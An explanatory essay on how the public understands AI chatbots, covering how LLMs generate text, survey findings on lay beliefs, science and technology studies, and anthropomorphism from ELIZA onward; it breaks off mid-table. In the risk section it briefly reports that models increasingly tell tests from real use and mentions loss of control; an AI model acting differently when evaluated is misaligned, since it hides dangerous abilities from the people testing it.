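# How the public understands AI, and what the sociology and history of technology add to judging its risks

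## Publics, experts and the study of technology

The public understanding of artificial intelligence (AI) is what people outside the field believe about what AI systems are, how they work and what harm they may do. Most people now meet AI as a chatbot, a program such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that answers typed questions in prose. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI systems by early 2026, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare. Few of those users have studied the technology, but they have formed beliefs about it. So have the legislators who write rules for it and the engineers who build it, and the three groups' beliefs differ.

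This section covers what lay people and experts believe about how AI works and how well founded those beliefs are. It also covers what the sociology and history of technology, which developed through the study of older machines, can contribute to judging AI's risks, and whether scholars from outside computer science should have a larger role in debates about those risks.

These questions are connected because every rule about AI rests on an assumption about how AI works. Suppose a lawmaker thinks a chatbot stores ready-written answers. A false answer would then look like a bad entry that the company failed to delete, and the obvious law would order the company to delete it. If the chatbot composes each answer afresh, there is no such entry and the law would not work. An engineer could correct the lawmaker's mistake. But if some of the harm comes from how offices, schools and families use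 the chatbot, the engineer's knowledge covers only part of the risk, and people who study those settings may also deserve to be heard.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

The core of a chatbot is a large language model (LLM), a program that developers train on vast amounts of text to produce likely continuations, and then train further to be useful. The model processes text as tokens, which are numbered fragments. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokeniser splits into "un", "h" and "appiness", numbered 359, 71 and 66291. The model converts each token number into a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes possible meanings of the fragment, and puts the vectors through many layers of arithmetic. In a step called attention, earlier text alters each vector. The vector for "bat" may start with features of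 both the animal and the sports equipment, but if "baseball" appeared earlier in the passage, the animal features may drop away.

The last layer gives a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. After "She put the kettle on for a cup of", the token "tea" gets a high probability, "coffee" a lower one and "gravel" almost none. The software picks one token, usually a likely one but not always the likeliest, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next one. A 300-word answer takes roughly 400 rounds of this. Because the choice is partly random, the same question can get different answers.

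The probabilities come from training. A new model contains billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, which start out more or less random. In pre-training, developers run the model over text drawn largely from the internet. At each point the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Bengio and colleagues write that pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples and runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. What the text contributed is spread across the weights, not stored as documents the model can look up. A model can reproduce passages that appeared often in training, but most of its output is new text.

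At this stage the model only continues text. Given a customer's letter of complaint, it might well produce the customer's next paragraph. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it on examples of instructions carried out correctly. Human raters then judge its answers, and reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, shifts the weights towards the kind of answer the raters preferred. Some of the feedback is automated. In mathematics or programming, software can check a result and reward the model when it is right. Developers also train models on the output of stronger ones, a method called distillation. Bengio and colleagues cite distillation work that used as few as 1,000 examples.

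The common remark that a chatbot "just predicts the next word" is therefore half right. A chatbot does produce text one token at a time, but the remark poorly explains why one token is likelier than another. By the time anyone uses the chatbot, feedback from raters and automatic checkers has changed the probabilities it first learned from internet text.

Leading models of 2026 can also generate intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it meets the grinder and stays dry until it drowns. A model without the intermediate step answered "sugar cube" and gave a justification for every line. A reasoning model listed several candidates, including a pencil and a candle, checked them against the clues and settled on a coffee bean. The chain of thought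 consists of ordinary tokens, each of which becomes part of the input for the next. It uses more computing power per question and sometimes includes irrelevant or repetitive steps.

ChatGPT combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. When someone asks which trains run from Leeds to York this Sunday, the model cannot answer reliably from its weights, because its training ended before the operator changed the timetable. Instead, it generates a search request in a format that the surrounding software recognises. The software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model uses them to generate its answer. An AI agent repeats this loop many times to pursue a goal set by the user, with further tools such as a browser or a code editor. In the chat window, an answer based partly on a web page can look much like one based on the weights alone.

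The outline of all this is public, though companies disclose little about their training data or the models they use only in-house. Engineers could in principle check every multiplication, but researchers can so far only partly explain why the trained weights yield one answer and not another.

### The kinds of AI risk

AI risk is the possibility of serious harm from AI through misuse, malfunction, loss of human control or wide social effects. Misuse is the best documented. Criminals already use AI systems to generate material for scams and blackmail. A malfunction is an unintended failure, such as a chatbot giving a user fabricated information. Loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues class as a malfunction, means that a system operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Based on evidence up to December 2025, they judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities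 for this. They also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which means testers could miss a dangerous ability. Models have become considerably more capable since then.

AI can have wide social effects even when every system works as its makers intended and no user means harm. Bengio and colleagues report early signs of falling demand for junior workers in some occupations where AI can do part of the work, such as writing, but no effect on overall employment.

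The evidence behind these categories is uneven. Scams have left victims and police files, while the evidence on loss of control comes from laboratory studies, modelling exercises and theoretical argument. The list also depends on who draws it up. The 2025 edition of the same assessment covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the 2026 edition left them out to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. A scholar who studies biased hiring software would probably have left out different risks.

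### What the sociology and history of technology study

Science and technology studies (STS) is the academic field that examines how people make, test, trust and use science and technology. It covers questions that knowing how a model generates text does not settle, such as whether a clerk will check the model's advice and whom the clerk's employer will blame when the advice is wrong. STS includes much of the sociology of technology, which studies the groups and organisations around a machine, and much of the history of technology, which traces how machines came to have their form and uses.

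*What is STS?*, from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, traces the field to the years between the world wars and names Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) as its best-known early product. Kuhn treated scientific facts as the outcome of investigations that social conditions help shape. Some STS scholars have continued in that direction, asking what makes a fact credible or how a new discipline emerges. Others study the effects and control of technology, asking how societies should measure risks and set safety standards, and who should take part in the decisions.

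Much of this work deals with sociotechnical systems, each of which is a technology together with the people, organisations and rules through which it works. In *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, Kudina and van de Poel (2024) use a version of this concept that consists of technologies, human agents and institutions. They use "institutions" to mean social rules, from statutes to habits.

Cars, for example, depend on roads, fuel, repair shops, traffic rules and people who can drive. Lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) add mass production, taxation and the car's associations with freedom and status. Licensing prevents some people from driving, and insurers charge more to drivers who crash. Each of these parts has its own history. Our World in Data's *How Britain built some of the world's safest roads* (2025) reports that a century ago, British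 drivers needed no lessons or test, only a paper licence that cost about 25 pence in today's money. Deaths per mile driven in Britain have fallen 22-fold since 1950.

*Motor-Vehicle Safety*, a 1999 review by the CDC, the US federal public health agency, reports that the country's road death rate fell from 18 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1925 to 1.7 in 1997. In 1966, after five years of rising death rates, Congress passed two safety acts. William Haddon, the physician who headed the new federal safety bureau, split the problem into driver, vehicle and road, and looked at each before, during and after a crash. Carmakers fitted energy-absorbing steering wheels and shatter-resistant windscreens. Road builders put up guardrails and signposts that break away on impact. States passed laws on drink-driving and seat belts. The CDC does not estimate how much each of these changes contributed to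 the fall in deaths.

Seat belts show the effect of a rule more clearly, because the belt stays the same when the law changes. The CDC reports that when a state lets police stop a driver just for not wearing one, belt use rises to between 1.5 and 4.3 times its former level and death rates fall by 13 to 46 per cent. Laws that let police act only after stopping the driver for another offence have less effect. The CDC also found that as many as 80 per cent of users misuse child seats, a problem that crash tests of correctly fitted seats would not reveal.

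Kudina and van de Poel apply the same reasoning to an algorithm that a government agency uses to look for welfare fraud. Programmers can test the algorithm against a measure of fairness, but there are several such measures and they conflict, so somebody must first decide which injustice matters most in this setting. Even then, the outcome depends on whether officials may depart from the algorithm's advice and whether citizens can object, bring evidence and appeal. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an AI system at the tax agency wrongly placed many citizens in high-risk categories. Kudina and van de Poel add that older systems adapted through the people in them, whereas some technical parts of an AI system can also adapt to their surroundings.

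*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) makes a stronger claim. Its title combines a standard accuracy score for classifiers with the title of Ralph Nader's 1965 book on dangerous cars, *Unsafe at Any Speed*. The paper argues that safety depends on the entire system of people, organisations, incentives and environments around AI, and that most safety research mistakenly tries to repair technology with more technology. The road figures support the point that no single fix is enough, but they give less support to the complaint about technical fixes, since steering wheels and windscreens were technical fixes. The concept of a system also isn't enough by itself to determine which part to repair first. Haddon needed his scheme of drivers, vehicles and roads, and counts of the dead, to decide that.

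### What social shaping claims

Rules and habits affect how a technology performs in use, and many STS scholars argue that social conditions also shape its design. MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999), in *Introductory essay*, contrast this idea of social shaping with technological determinism, which they divide into two theories. The first is a theory of society, that technologies cause social change, which they consider partly true. The historian Lynn White traced feudalism to the stirrup, which let armoured riders fight without falling off and so favoured a society organised to support them. But Anglo-Saxon England had the stirrup and did not become feudal before the Norman Conquest. The second is a theory of technology, that machines develop by their own logic, outside society. MacKenzie and Wajcman reject this theory, partly because it encourages people to adapt to technical change instead of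 influencing it.

Thomas Edison's light bulb shows how economics can shape a technology. Edison had to sell electric light for no more than gas light, and the copper in the wires was a large cost. Wires that carried less current could be thinner, but the heat in a filament is proportional to its resistance and to the square of the current, so a bulb that runs on half the current needs four times the resistance to glow as brightly. Edison therefore looked for a high-resistance filament, and found one largely by trial and error. Competition with gas set the price he had to meet, and the laws of electricity determined which designs could meet it.

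In the early nineteenth century, the American James Finley wanted local builders to pay to use his patented suspension bridge, so he chose proportions that made the calculations easy for craftworkers. By contrast, Claude-Louis Navier, a French state engineer who hoped for promotion as a mathematical scientist, designed a bridge to show what deductive mathematics could do.

MacKenzie and Wajcman reject the determinist reply that social influences stop mattering in the long run because the best technology wins. They argue that people disagree about what is best, as employers and workers do. They also argue that early adoption reinforces itself, because a widely used technology attracts the effort that improves it while its rivals stagnate. They concede that critics have found weaknesses in the favourite examples. The evidence that other keyboard layouts are better than QWERTY is ambiguous at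 best. The argument therefore shows that the winner need not have been the best at the start, but not that societies often get stuck with something plainly inferior.

Physical facts still matter. Some of Finley's bridges fell down. MacKenzie and Wajcman describe what society shapes as "obdurate physical reality", and they preferred the word "shaping" to "construction" because "construction" can suggest that nothing real is there. Brey, in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, distinguishes this mild position from two that go further. Strong constructivists explain a technology's success without any appeal to its actual properties, and actor-network theorists give people, devices and natural forces the same standing in an explanation. Wiebe Bijker, a leading strong constructivist, held that machines work because the relevant groups have accepted them.

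Declining to say whether a machine works can help a historian avoid crediting every success to merit. It does not help in judging risk, because an analyst who does this cannot say whether the machine is dangerous. The philosopher Langdon Winner complained in 1991 that constructivists neglected the consequences of technology and the people its makers had shut out, and that they avoided moral judgement altogether. Brey thinks the complaint was largely accurate when Winner made it, but notes that some later studies have examined consequences.

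The mild position fits chatbots well enough. Companies decide what their raters should reward, and far more online text is in English than in most other languages. Bengio and colleagues report that performance tends to decline in languages with a smaller share of the training data. That shortfall has social origins, and it is also a measurable property of the model's weights. Developers can reduce it with more text or different training, and a user in Lagos or Dhaka will encounter it whatever anyone believes about the model.

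## What people think a chatbot is doing

What users believe about a chatbot affects what they type, which answers they accept and whom they blame for a bad one. For *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral, and asked who was responsible for the manipulation. Some blamed the company and its developers, some the model and some the users. Assigning blame this way is hard without some idea of what the model does.

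### Folk theories, mental models and metaphors

A folk theory is an informal explanation that people use to make sense of a system and decide how to act towards it. Someone who calls a plumber's number from a chatbot without checking it, because "it looks these things up", is acting on a folk theory. A folk theory can be correct. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that "folk" describes the kind of explanation and not the person giving it, so a researcher can hold both a technical account and a folk theory of the same model.

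The term "folk theory" overlaps with "mental model", and *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) treats the two together. A mental model is a person's internal picture of a system's parts and what passes between them. It can be detailed and correct, as a network engineer's picture of the internet may be, whereas a folk theory is informal by definition. People also pass folk theories on in words, while a mental model may stay unspoken until a researcher asks about it. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues had 21 people go through the steps of booking a hotel with ChatGPT, which used Expedia's service, and with Gemini, which used Google's own. Participants then drew where their data went. Their drawings for ChatGPT were simpler and more alike, and they trusted that arrangement more, although it passed their details to a second company.

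In 2023 the writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web to make a point about compression, since a JPEG is an image file that discards detail to save space. In Lin's account, a metaphor like this becomes a folk theory when people detach it from its original point and use it to explain everything the system does.

*AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) asked 63 students why chatbots "hallucinate", meaning produce fluent false statements. Five said they did not know, six left the question blank, and the other 52 offered a cause, though nine of them were unsure of it. A student with a wrong explanation, unlike one with none, already has a reason to trust or distrust the chatbot's next answer.

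### The Searchlight survey

The Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 US adults in August 2025. The Institute's analysis focused on attitudes, but it released the full dataset. In a blog post, *How do people think AI works?* (2026), Punya Mishra, who writes about education and technology, used the data to examine beliefs about how AI works.

Most respondents (86 per cent) knew that a chatbot writes and answers questions with text. When the pollsters asked what AI is doing as it responds to a prompt, 45 per cent chose "looking up the exact answer in a database". Another 28 per cent thought it was using patterns it had learned to guess which words should come next, which Mishra counts as correct. Of the rest, 21 per cent thought it was following a script of prewritten responses, and 6 per cent thought a human in the background was writing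 each answer.

When asked how AI is trained, 39 per cent correctly chose the answer that it had read huge amounts of text. A third thought programmers had written down rules for how to write, and 23 per cent thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. When asked what it means for an AI to hallucinate, 51 per cent knew it was making things up, while 21 per cent thought the AI "creates images in its mind" and 18 per cent thought too many questions had overwhelmed it. Mishra concludes that half the public does not know that AI can make things up. The question doesn't show this, because it tested whether people knew the term, and people can notice a chatbot's errors without knowing the word for them.

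Regular users did no better on the question about how a chatbot produces a reply. Of these users, 27 per cent chose the next-word answer and 44 per cent the database answer, almost the same as in the whole sample. On hallucination, 49 per cent of users and 52 per cent of non-users answered correctly. The survey's margin of error is 3.2 points, and wider for subgroups, so neither gap is good evidence of a real difference. Frequent users and graduates did do better on the question about training, and the youngest adults did best.

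The difference may arise because newspapers report what data companies use to train their models, while nothing in a chat window shows whether the program is composing an answer or fetching one. Regular use doesn't teach much of the vocabulary either. YouGov (2026) found in April that 41 per cent of daily AI users could identify the term "LLM", against 34 per cent of all Americans.

### How far the wording produced the result

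The four answers about replies add up to 100 per cent, which leaves no room for "don't know", although 42 per cent of the sample had never used a chatbot. If everyone had picked at random, each answer would have drawn 25 per cent. The 28 per cent for next-word prediction is within the margin of error of that, so the survey can't show that even a quarter of Americans know how a chatbot writes. Random choice doesn't explain the other figures, because respondents clearly found the database plausible and the hidden human implausible. The survey shows which explanation people find most natural when they have to choose, but it is less certain how many of the 45 per cent believed the database explanation before they were asked.

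The answer options were also uneven. "Guessing" is an unflattering word for a process that often gives right answers, and someone impressed by a chatbot might have rejected that option because of the word alone. No option described a program that searches the web and then writes a summary, although some chatbots already did this in 2025. A respondent who had seen links under an answer could reasonably have chosen the database option as the closest match.

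*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) includes questions that remove this ambiguity. One describes a chatbot "that cannot search the web or use other lookup tools", which gives a correct answer, and asks what the model did. The right option is that it generated the answer from patterns in its training without looking anything up. A well-informed person could still hesitate, because the test marks as wrong an option about applying facts that the model memorised in training. That option is close to correct if the weights are, as Lin describes them, a kind of memory, a compressed and biased encoding of the training text.

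The researchers gave their 13 questions to 61 people without a background in AI, each of whom had just worked through one of two interactive teaching tools. The two groups averaged 7.4 and 8.7. Nobody took the test beforehand, so the scores can't show how much anyone learned. But the difference between producing an answer and retrieving one was among the three hardest topics for the lower-scoring group, so the idea seems to be difficult even when the question is fair and people have just had the lesson.

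### What comes to mind as AI

In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults to name, in a few words, "the first type of artificial intelligence (AI) that comes to mind" (Pew Research Center 2026, questionnaire). The question was open-ended, so it didn't suggest answers. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 29 per cent named chatbots. The next most common answers were robots and science fiction, including *The Terminator* (8 per cent), images and videos (7 per cent), and generative AI or LLMs (6 per cent). Three per cent named search engines.

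That last figure is compatible with the Searchlight result, because a person can think of ChatGPT when asked about AI and also think that ChatGPT works by looking things up. Pew's question prompts people to name a product, so the answers reveal little about how people think the product works. They do show that "AI" brings a chatbot to mind for fewer than a third of Americans. Surveys about "AI" in general therefore collect opinions about several different things.

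People can also use the word "AI" in a narrower sense than its technical one. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 students for *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, and all of them considered Microsoft's chatbot Copilot a clear example of AI. The students tended to put the software that picks videos on TikTok in a separate category, "the algorithm", although it also relies on machine learning.

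### Theories in people's own words

The search theory is still the most common when people are interviewed without a list of answers to choose from. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), an interview study by Zhang and colleagues, grouped ChatGPT users by how they thought it produced replies. Eight saw it as a "super searcher" and six as a "stochastic parrot", a phrase from a well-known critique of LLMs for a program that strings together likely words. The remaining four saw it as "magic" that takes in a message and gives back an answer. One of them said she had never thought about it before, so "magic" may be closer to not knowing than to a theory.

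Seymour and colleagues had their students use Copilot to research a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. Most described it as a search engine that summarises its results, but they disagreed about how it chooses them. Some thought it took the top-ranked pages, others the pages with the most clicks or the facts that most sources repeat. Some students wrote long prompts because they thought more detailed prompts got more detailed answers, while others split their prompts up because they thought the program loses track of long ones. Many expected the same question to get the same answer later if the sources had not changed. A search engine would probably do this, but Copilot chooses tokens partly at random, so its answer may differ. When Copilot did badly, students often blamed their own wording.

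*Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) used focus groups to find out where such theories come from. People interpret terms they have heard, such as "machine learning", draw conclusions from their own use and compare the chatbot with familiar objects. "Machine learning" might mislead people by suggesting a machine that learns from whoever is talking to it. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees believed that users' conversations went into ChatGPT's knowledge base.

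Some theories that researchers record as mistakes are partly true. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* lists as a misconception the idea that a long conversation can affect the model's "memory retention" and so cause false answers. But a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once. Once the start of a conversation no longer fits, the model replies without it and is then quite likely to contradict it.

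Using chatbots does not reliably correct people's theories of how they work, and neither does avoiding them. Knor (2025), in *Error Imaginations*, held two focus groups with 24 German students. Most had never used a chatbot for political information, and they stayed away because of errors they imagined rather than errors they had encountered. Knor argues that such people never get the experience that could correct them. The Searchlight figures suggest that the experience might not have taught them much about how chatbots work anyway. People also interpret the same failure differently. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* cites research in which experienced users took a nonsensical reply for an error, while novices thought the model had done it of its own accord.

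These studies are small and rely heavily on students. They show which theories exist and how people use them, but only surveys can show how common each one is.

### One request under four theories

Suppose a local historian asks a chatbot without web access for a published source on the eighteenth-century bell-founders of a small market town. It replies with an author, an article title, a journal, a year and page numbers. The article may exist, but the training text probably contained little about these bell-founders, and the model may have combined a likely surname with a likely title to describe an article nobody wrote. The historian's next step depends on what they think the chatbot is doing when it answers.

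| Theory | What the historian expects | What the historian checks |
|---|---|---|
| It looks answers up in a database | An entry or no entry; a reference this precise must exist | Whether the entry is out of date |
| It follows a script | A stock reply, since nobody would prepare one on this subject; a detailed reply must have had an author | Whether the company is trustworthy |
| It predicts the next word | Text in the form of a reference, whose details may match nothing | Whether the article exists, in a library catalogue |
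| It is like a knowledgeable person | An expert who has read the article, and who would admit to not knowing one | Whether the chatbot is sure, by asking it |

Only the next-word theory gives the historian a reason to go straight to the catalogue. The historian ought to give up the script theory at this point, since no company could write replies in advance about every town's bell-founders, but may keep believing it if they never think about that.

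Asking a chatbot whether it is sure is the weakest way to check its answer. Lincroft and colleagues wrote a question in which a model generates the statement that it is 99 per cent sure the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin. The percentage is generated text like the rest of the sentence, and so is any explanation the model produces afterwards of how it reached its answer. A person who can give page numbers has probably seen the page, but a historian who trusts a chatbot's citation for the same reason is applying that sensible rule where it fails.

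Asking the question again in a new chat is a slightly better check. A database would return the same entry, so a different reference the second time is a warning that the chatbot may have made one up. Getting the same reference twice proves little, because a model can repeat a made-up reference.

The next-word theory can also lead a historian who takes it to mean that the chatbot "only guesses" to throw away a real reference without checking it. Models often get famous books right because those titles appear many times in the training text. The historian can use the theory to decide what to check, but not to estimate how likely a reference is to be real.

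### When the chatbot does look things up

The database theory is partly true when a chatbot has web search switched on. Seymour and colleagues call their students' idea that Copilot searches and then summarises "surprisingly close" to how it works. Search engines now generate summaries too. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026) reports that 60 per cent of US adults read the ones at the top of search results, and another 10 per cent were not sure whether they did.

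Web search changes the kind of error a chatbot is likely to make. The model still composes the answer, and it can misreport a page or attach a link unrelated to the claim. A student interviewed by Seymour and colleagues asked Copilot about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and approved of a link that seemed to come from Britain's National Health Service. When the interviewer asked what the page was about, the student found advice on talking to people in distress, from a training programme with "thyme" in its name. The link raised a doubt, but the student still thought Copilot's claims were correct because they sounded logical.

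The historian therefore has to open the link and read the source, not just check that it exists, since the link will probably lead to a real page. Few people do this. *Where Information Comes From*, a study by CNTI, a research centre that works on news and technology, draws on interviews with weekly chatbot users in the United States and India. Many took the presence of links as proof of accuracy, and one reasoned that being able to check made checking unnecessary. Another called chatbots "nothing but a library". Interviewees did check when an answer contradicted what they already thought or when a mistake would be costly. Neither reason applies to an obscure subject such as bell-founders, about which the historian has no prior opinion and little to lose by being wrong.

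The students in Seymour and colleagues' study often planned to verify answers with the same search engines they thought Copilot was using. Checking this way can catch a summary that misreports its sources, if the student reads the pages, but it is much less useful when the sources themselves are wrong.

### Next-word prediction and five other misconceptions

Mishra counts "it guesses the next words" as a correct answer to what a chatbot does, and Lin lists the same answer as the first of six misconceptions. Lin agrees that the model does this at each step, but considers it a mistake to treat this as a full account of the product and to conclude that the product can't do anything difficult. Lin cites an LLM connected to online genetics databases that scored 0.83 on a genomics test, where models without such tools scored 0.44 at best, although all of them produced text by predicting the next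 word.

Lin argues that each misconception confuses two things, such as how a model was trained and how the finished product behaves. The second misconception, that a chatbot produces "the average of the internet", confuses the range of answers a model could give with the one it gave. Training gives the model probabilities for a wide range of continuations, including unusual ones. Bland answers come largely from cautious settings, standard instructions and training on what raters prefer. The complaint does have some support. In an experiment Lin cites, stories written with AI help were judged more creative individually but were also more like each other.

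The third is that models simply memorise their training text. This is the closest to the survey's database answer, but models memorise only some boilerplate and famous passages.

The fourth comes in two opposite versions, that a chatbot remembers everything about its users and that it remembers nothing. Lin distinguishes three places where information can be. The first is the model's weights, which do not change during use. The second is the current conversation, which is part of the model's input for as long as it fits. The third is any records the company keeps outside the model and may insert into later conversations. If the historian returns a week later and the chatbot brings up bell-founders, the information most likely came from such a record. The historian could ask the company to delete the record, but removing information from the weights would be much harder.

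The fifth misconception is that a company's later training is a removable filter over a neutral core. That training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge. Companies can also add separate filters, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 is censored in both ways. On topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests, a filter in its official app can interrupt or overwrite a reply. Some of the censorship is also in the weights, so outside groups who downloaded them had to retrain or edit the model to reduce it.

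The sixth is also a pair of opposing views, that LLMs think like humans and that they understand nothing. Lin replies that LLMs are capable at tasks without having human-like understanding, a view that is itself disputed.

Lin's taxonomy can be too strict. Lin applies it to publishers' rules for authors, including a warning from the Association for Psychological Science that LLMs can generate content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin counts this as an example of the first misconception because it treats language and science as opposed. But the warning is true, and an author who takes it seriously will check the content, which is presumably what the association wants. By Lin's definition, a misconception must invite a mistaken inference, and this warning hardly does.

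### What a lay explanation has to get right

The worked example suggests judging an explanation by the checks it leads people to make. A useful explanation for the historian might be that a chatbot composes each answer from patterns in the text it was trained on, and produces false statements in the same way as true ones, often sounding just as sure. Some chatbots search the web first, but they can misreport what they find, so the historian still needs to find the source and read it.

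*Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026) describes an educational jigsaw. One of its cards explains that the model has no store of texts to search for an answer, that lookup happens outside the model, and that what the model writes may not match what a search finds. The card does not explain that search results become part of the model's input, which is why a good search usually improves the answer.

Both explanations leave out the raters, the filters and the company's records, among other things. These omissions don't matter to the historian, but someone deciding whether to type a medical history into a chatbot needs to know about the records first, and a journalist writing about political censorship needs to know about later training and filters. Lin's six misconceptions cover more decisions than any one person is likely to face, so the best short explanation depends on which decision the person is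 making.

It is unclear how much explanations help. Lincroft and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Zhao and colleagues, who compared interactive lessons with static pages and with no lesson. The interactive lessons improved people's understanding of fairness, diversity and data representation, but scores on language models fell in every group. In Seymour and colleagues' study, most students did not open the citations, even though the students had heard of hallucinations and believed that important answers need checking. The researchers suggest making checking easier with a button beside the answer that opens the same question in an ordinary search engine.

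## Why people see a mind in a chatbot

The historian who asks a chatbot whether it is sure of a reference is treating it as something that can be sure. This is anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits such as beliefs, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. Unlike a folk theory, anthropomorphism need not explain anything. A driver who curses a car when it won't start attributes some malice to it without having a theory of how the engine works.

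### Talking, believing and treating

People talk as if a system had a mind whenever they use mental words for it, and they can do this without believing that it has one. Someone who complains that her printer hates her need not think it has feelings. People believe that a system has a mind when they take the claim to be true and draw conclusions from it, as when someone worries that a chatbot is lonely overnight. They treat a system as having a mind when they rely on the idea for some purpose without deciding whether it is true. A chess player may predict a program's moves by asking what it is trying to do, without considering whether it really tries to do anything.

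People who say that a chatbot is conscious, meaning that it has experiences of its own, may believe it, may be treating the chatbot as if it were, or may only be talking that way. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, lists ten attitudes that may lie behind the claim. Some involve only talk. The company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, markets it as an "empathetic friend" but notes on a help page that it is not sentient, and a person answering a survey may choose "conscious" because it seems to be the expected answer. Treating a chatbot as conscious is close to what some philosophers call acceptance, which means using a claim as a premise without judging it true. Physicists use Newton's mechanics this way, and somebody might accept that a chatbot is conscious as a precaution, in case it is. Beliefs range from a newcomer's reasonable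 guess, which the person gives up on learning more, to delusions that no evidence can shift. Peters doesn't estimate how common each attitude is, but the list gives a reason for caution about surveys, because respondents with quite different attitudes can all tick the same box.

### ELIZA and its users

The best-known reports of people seeing a mind in a chatbot are about ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. Weizenbaum (1966) explained that ELIZA searched each typed sentence for keywords, matched it to a template and rearranged the pieces. If someone typed "It seems that you hate me", ELIZA put a stock phrase before the words between "you" and "me" and printed "What makes you think I hate you". It would have done the same with any other verb. When it found no keyword, it printed a remark without content or reused something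 from earlier in the conversation. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried contained about 50 keywords.

ELIZA's most famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's statements into questions. Weizenbaum (1967) explains in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that he chose this role because a patient who mentions a boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. The patient therefore supplies the knowledge and insight that the program lacks. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum built the program to study such interpretation and misinterpretation, not to invent a chatbot.

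In the 1967 paper Weizenbaum also told a story that later accounts of ELIZA often repeat. His secretary, who had long watched him work on the program and knew it was a machine, asked to try it. After typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. He took this as a sign of how well the program kept up an illusion of understanding. When he retold the story in a 1976 book, he drew a harsher lesson, that brief exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

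The story does not support that conclusion. The secretary asked for privacy from her employer, as people do when they write in a diary. Weizenbaum told first-time users to imagine a problem and pretend that they were talking to a psychiatrist, so she may have been playing a part, or talking to ELIZA as if it were listening without believing that it was. He did report that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. Those users mistook the program for a person, which is different from believing that a program has a mind.

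The record is also thin. In the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), David Berry notes that later writers often confuse the secretary with the "young lady" in Weizenbaum's published sample conversation. Berry could not identify either woman. The archive holds different versions of the conversation, which suggests that Weizenbaum tidied it for print. The program gave its name to the "Eliza effect", which Douglas Hofstadter defined as people's readiness to read "far more understanding than is warranted" into words strung together by a computer.

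Weizenbaum wrote that once observers understood how a program worked, its "magic" would crumble and they would think they could have written it themselves. That may have been true of ELIZA, whose rules fit in a short article, but even researchers can only partly explain an LLM's answers.

### What makes a chatbot seem human

Users can see a mind in a modern chatbot without playing a part. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement*, had 1,100 people in ten countries talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. The participants knew it was an AI system, and the researchers had instructed the model not to claim to have a body or emotions. Afterwards, 68 per cent rated it somewhat or completely humanlike, 78 per cent rated it empathetic and 75 per cent rated it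 conscious.

Many of those who chose "conscious" on the five-point scale may have meant little more than "responsive". When the researchers asked people to describe in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not, about 32 per cent mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24 per cent its grasp of their point of view and 23 per cent its speed. Fewer than 0.5 per cent mentioned consciousness.

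In a second experiment, 2,400 people in six countries talked to versions of the chatbot that differed in design. The most humanlike one had a human name, an informal style, varying response times and a warm manner. People rated it 0.39 points more humanlike than the plainest version on the five-point scale, but no more conscious, intelligent or competent. They wrote more to it, but did not entrust more points to it in a game that measured trust. The effects may vary by country. Humanlike design seemed to raise reported trust in Brazil, and one version seemed to lower it in Japan, but this evidence is weak because only about 100 people in each country used each version.

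In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,000 interactions. An LLM's competence predicted how much people trusted it but not how human it seemed, while its warmth and grasp of the user's perspective predicted both. People might therefore trust a cold but accurate chatbot without seeing it as human.

### What researchers and the public believe about subjective experience

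Surveys that define their terms get more cautious answers. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 US adults and 582 researchers who had published in leading AI venues for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). They defined subjective experience as the ability to perceive and feel things, such as sights, sounds, pleasure or pain, from one's own point of view. They then asked some respondents how likely it was that an AI system with this ability existed at the time (May 2024) or would exist by later dates.

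| Date | AI researchers (median) | US public (median) |
|---|---|---|
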